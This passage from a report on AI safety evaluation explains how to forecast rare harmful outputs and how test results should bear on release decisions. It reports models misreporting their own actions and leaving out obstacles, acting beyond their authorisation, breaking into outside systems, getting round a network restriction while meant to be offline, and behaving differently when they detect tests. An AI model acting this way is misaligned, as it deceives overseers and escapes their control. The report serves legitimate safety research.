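5. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach.
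6. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow one of them, the Gumbel pattern, which would make the plot in step 4 approximately straight.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most failure-prone has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 and the tenth has 1 in a million. For simplicity, draw the line through just those two points. On a base-10 log scale, the probability rises from −6 for the top 1% of queries to −5 for the top 0.1%, so the distance from zero shrinks by a sixth. Under the Gumbel assumption, it shrinks by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in queries:

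| Number of queries | Log10 of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | −4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.89 | about 1 in 800 |

The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore be more than 30 times as likely to cause a failure as any query in the test. Failures can also come from volume alone. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

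Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared these with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases.

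Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by far more, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

The researchers also tried fitting a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, not just the top ten, but ordinary queries were evidently a poor guide to the worst ones. The forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Predictions of how often a query would exceed a high elicitation probability were off by three to four orders of magnitude, compared with less than one for the method based on the top ten.

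Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, so their method doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's responses or users who find new applications. They also never tested it beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would be a millionfold increase, and a line fitted to ten points is weak support for extrapolating that far. If a model behaves well because it detects tests, the elicitation probabilities the method starts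 from will also be too low.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The second step requires many samples. If one in 10,000 responses to a query is harmful, 500 samples will contain no harmful response 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

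The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, for instance by weakening the pattern associated with refusing requests. They sample responses from this version and have another model judge which are harmful. They weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. If half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those, the original's probability of harm is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

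The two versions have to be fairly similar, or a few heavily weighted responses will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, let the original finish responses that the unsafe version started, and search for the settings that give the most stable estimate. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

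One study found that testing only one response per prompt can make a model look much safer than it is. The study gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, single most likely response | Answered at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
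| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

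Estimates for many prompts are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest probabilities of harm among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewritten requests at random, so rewrites of the same request could fall in both groups. The second group was also only a little over twice as large as the first, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated to groups up to hundreds of times larger. The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and the fitted line to extrapolate them to deployment scale.

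Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers couldn't use it on a leading commercial model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from small models that don't reason before answering. The method also depends on the judge, which may overlook harm, especially if a capable model is trying to conceal it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's responses. Its method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. For those two models,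 however, it measured only excessively long output, which is expensive but not catastrophic. Its prompts also come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so its probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users would encounter a failure.

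## When should a weak result change a release decision?

Suppose a developer will release a model if its estimated risk of serious harm is below 2%. A test result that moves the estimate from 1% to 0.3% does not change the decision, but one that moves it from 1.9% to 2.1% stops the release. A small update matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. The developer can work out how likely that is before running the test.

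### How far the estimate can move

Scores have a standard deviation of 1, so before the test the possible posterior means have a standard deviation of

ρ × outcome SD

In model F's class, this is 0.4 × 10 = 4 misbehaviours per 100,000 conversations, around a mean of 50. If the developer's limit is 55, the result has an 11% chance of pushing the estimate over it. If the limit is 60, the chance is only 0.6%, even though 16% of the models in the class actually exceed that limit.

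For harm that starts at a threshold of severity, the developer can solve the earlier formula for the probability of harm to find the score at which the risk reaches its limit. With a 1% prior and ρ = 0.3, the risk rises above 2% only if the score is worse than z = +1.22, and falls below 0.1% only if the score is better than z = −2.07.

| Predictive strength, ρ | Chance that the result lifts a 1% risk above 2% | Chance that it brings the risk below 0.1% |
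|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 86% |

A weak evaluation can therefore sometimes justify a delay, but it can seldom certify that a model is safe, because the two decisions have different thresholds. A developer preparing a release presumably already thinks the risk is acceptable, so a moderately bad score may be enough to stop the release. Certifying safety requires showing that the risk is far lower than anyone would have assumed without the test. A weak test seldom raises the estimated risk by a large factor either. Raising it tenfold, to 10%, would take a score of z = +3.7, which only about one model in 8,500 would get.

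The strong test puts fewer models above 2% risk than the weak test does, because most models are harmless and a strong test usually confirms this. The models it does put above 2% have an average risk of 17%, compared with 3% for the weak test (ρ = 0.3).

### What each mistake costs

The 2% limit should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that holding back a harmless model for three months costs $10 million, and releasing a harmful one costs $490 million. Suppose also that the delay gives the developer time to find and fix any serious fault, so delaying a harmful model is no mistake. If P is the probability of harm, the expected cost is 490P for releasing and 10(1 − P) for delaying. The two are equal at

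P = cost of a wrongful delay / (cost of a wrongful delay + cost of a wrongful release) = 10/500 = 2%

Without a test, the developer would release a model with a 1% risk, at an expected cost of $4.9 million. A test with ρ = 0.3 would make it delay 11% of such models. About 97% of those delays would be unnecessary, but the rest would stop about a third of the harmful models. Per model tested, the test prevents $1.61 million of expected harm and adds $1.07 million in unnecessary delays. For this decision alone, it is worth running only if it costs less than the difference, about $540,000.

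The same calculation with other costs of a wrongful release gives very different values:

| Cost of a wrongful release | Release if risk is below | Decision without a test | Value of a test with ρ = 0.3 | Value of a test with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 10% | Release | under $200 | $550,000 |
| $490 million | 2% | Release | $540,000 | $4.2 million |
| $9.99 billion | 0.1% | Delay | $55,000 | $8.3 million |

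In the first row, hardly any score on the weak test would be bad enough to stop the release. In the last row, the developer would delay by default, and the weak test rarely produces a score good enough to change that. The strong test is worth about 150 times as much as the weak one in that row. The weak test is therefore most valuable when the developer is already fairly close to changing its mind, rather than when the stakes are highest.

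These values assume that scores and severity are jointly normal. If a few dangerous models score well because they recognise the test, the weak test is worth even less in the last row, where its only use is to permit a release.

### Reasons to run the test anyway

Developers can also use a test to find faults and fix them. If an agent lies about its work in one test, the developer can read the transcript, look for the cause and retrain the model, even if the overall score is weak evidence of how the model compares with others. For example, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after tests showed that they had become easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

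Running the test on every model also gives the developer the data needed to estimate ρ. But acting on the scores leaves gaps in the data, because the developer never sees how an unreleased model would have behaved in deployment. If the developer in the example permanently held back the 11% of models with the worst scores, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.25 among the rest. Limited internal use of models that fail the test could provide some of the missing data.

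### How people react to weak evidence

People often react too strongly to weak evidence, even when they know exactly how weak it is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes an online experiment with 500 people. A computer picked either a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. For example, the green deck might contain 55% diamonds and 45% spades, and the purple deck the reverse. Participants knew what was in both decks, saw one card from the chosen deck, and stated the probability that the deck was green. With these decks, the correct answer after seeing a diamond is 55%.

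The researchers varied the decks to give 16 strengths of evidence, with the correct probability of the favoured deck ranging from 50.5% to about 95%. Participants overreacted when the correct probability was below 60% and underreacted when it was above two-thirds, with the switch estimated at 64%. Participants treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. On the researchers' fitted curve, the predicted response is about 56% when the correct answer is 55%, and about 83% when it is 90%.

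An answer of 64% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and many safety evaluations are weaker than that. When an evaluation with 30% recall and a 10% false alarm rate passes a model, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being sound is only about 1.3. On the fitted curve, such a pass would lower a 5% risk to 3.7% instead of the correct 3.9%, which is a small error. Taking a standardised score at face value when ρ is 0.3 is a much bigger error, but the experiment didn't test for it because participants knew how informative each card was.

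Participants also paid too much for weak evidence. In another part of the experiment, they could buy one card for $0.50, two for $1.50 or three for $3 before making their guess. A card that could raise the probability to only 57% or less wasn't worth buying, but most participants bought at least one when the figure was 52.5% or 55%. When a card could raise the probability to 73%, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of participants bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but not why people bought too few of the good cards. A developer that made the same mistake would run too many weak tests and spend too little on the few good ones.

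Participants overreacted to one weak card, but they gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that should have led to the same answer. A developer may therefore overreact to each weak test alone and still underreact when several agree. However, participants always saw the single cards first, so they may just have become more cautious over time.

The experiment had low stakes and an artificial task, but Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved more than the news justified when the result was still far off, and less near the end. In the experiment, people's overreaction to weak cards shrank with practice over 12 rounds.

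### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex because of its own alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of its own actions.

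According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The tests clearly contributed to the decision, but these accounts don't show how much weight OpenAI gave them. They omit the names, types and scores of the two evaluations, as well as the threshold and whether OpenAI had set it in advance. Knowing the types would help because a bad result in a realistic simulation might deserve more weight than one in a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both fixed tests, such as one for respecting warnings, and forecasts from simulated internal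 use of Codex.

OpenAI could have reached the same decision because of the test results or mostly because of recent incidents. Suppose its limit was a 2% risk of serious harm and its prior was 1%. Bad scores of z = +1 on two overlapping tests, each with ρ = 0.3 and with a correlation of 0.65 between them, would raise the estimated risk to 1.9%, so slightly worse scores would put it over the limit. Now suppose recent incidents had already raised the prior to 3%. OpenAI models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face that July, and another had accessed an Australian health database. Even an average score on one such test would then leave the estimate at 2.4%, and OpenAI would need a good score to go ahead with the release.

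Tests of the previous model also show why a single evaluation of this kind may be a weak guide. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both findings can be true, because a model can respect limits better in most tasks and worse in hacking tasks, but a developer relying on only one would have reached a conclusion that depended on which it used.

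OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI therefore can't simply have required a new model to do at least as well as the last one on every test of honest reporting. Perhaps GPT-6.2's problem was milder, or OpenAI thought that its safeguards were now good enough.

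GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi argues that tests become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This conclusion follows if awareness improved the new model's scores, but the quoted results don't establish that it did.

### Safety margins and precautionary classification

Instead of delaying a release, a developer can respond to weak evidence by adding a safety margin, so that the estimate must be well below the limit. Suppose the limit for model F's class is 60 misbehaviours per 100,000 conversations, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is lower. After a test with ρ = 0.4, the remaining standard deviation is 9.2, so the estimate has to be below 45. Only about 10% of models in the class would pass, although 84% have true rates below the limit. With ρ = 0.9, the remaining standard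 deviation is 4.4, the estimate has to be below 53, and about 62% would pass.

Such a margin gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a better test lets them release more good models. But it is a poor substitute for estimating how bad each error would be. The 2% threshold in the earlier example already treats a wrongful release as 49 times as bad as a wrongful delay. Adding a margin to that threshold counts the same concern twice, unless the margin covers doubt about the prior, the relative harm of the two errors, or ρ.

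Another approach is to assume that a model is dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't, so that the developer can act before settling what a weak test has shown. OpenAI, for example, said it was treating its three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and it added safeguards to match. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High-capability model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

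Suppose that in the cost example, extra safeguards would cost $2 million in lost business and prevent 80% of the expected harm. Releasing the model with them is then the cheapest choice for any risk between 0.5% and 7.4%. With a 1% prior and ρ = 0.3, the test has less than a 0.1% chance of raising the risk estimate enough to justify a delay, down from 11% without the safeguards option. It has a 34% chance of lowering the estimate enough that the safeguards aren't worth their cost. The test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to add safeguards than whether to delay. These results depend on the 80% figure, which a developer would have to estimate from further tests.

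### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first, monitors its behaviour, and expands access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and continued testing the model during that period. It planned to give GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers before allowing wider defensive use. Joey KL, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should make gradual deployment a systematic part of safety assurance because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Beta testing is already standard practice for other software.

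The first stage of a release can predict a model's later misbehaviour rate much better than a weakly predictive pre-release test. In the earlier example, the median misbehaviour rate was 10 per 100,000 responses and one standard deviation was a factor of ten. A model at the median would produce about ten cases in a first stage of 100,000 responses, and chance would typically change that count by about a third. If graders catch every case, a count that precise has a correlation of about 0.99 with the model's underlying rate. Early users may differ from later ones, but even if that typically changed the rate by a factor of two, the correlation would still be about 0.95, compared with 0.3 for the pre-release test in that example.

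Staging also lowers how safe a model has to look before the first stage. If harm grows in proportion to use, limiting the first stage to 1% of the expected use would reduce the cost of a wrongful release from $490 million to $4.9 million. The highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe would then rise from 2% to 67%, so hardly any result from a weak test would stop the first stage.

The main objection is that some harms can't be undone. The calculation assumes that the developer can stop after the first few cases, but nobody can take back working instructions for a weapon once a user has them. Monitoring may also be too slow. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run didn't stop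 until about two and a half hours later. That response might be fast enough to limit a fault that does a little harm each time, but not to prevent an agent from copying data or damaging a system.

A small release stage also provides little evidence about the worst harms, because very rare failures are unlikely to appear in it. If the first users are vetted testers, the developer learns little about how criminals would use the model. A model that detected a limited release could also, in principle, behave well until access widened.

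For severe harms that can't be reversed, the developer has to decide before the first stage of release, which makes delay more attractive. The developer has to use that delay to repair the model, strengthen safeguards or run a test that measures something closer to the harm. Waiting alone doesn't reduce the risk, and rerunning the same test on an unchanged model would add almost no information to the first score.
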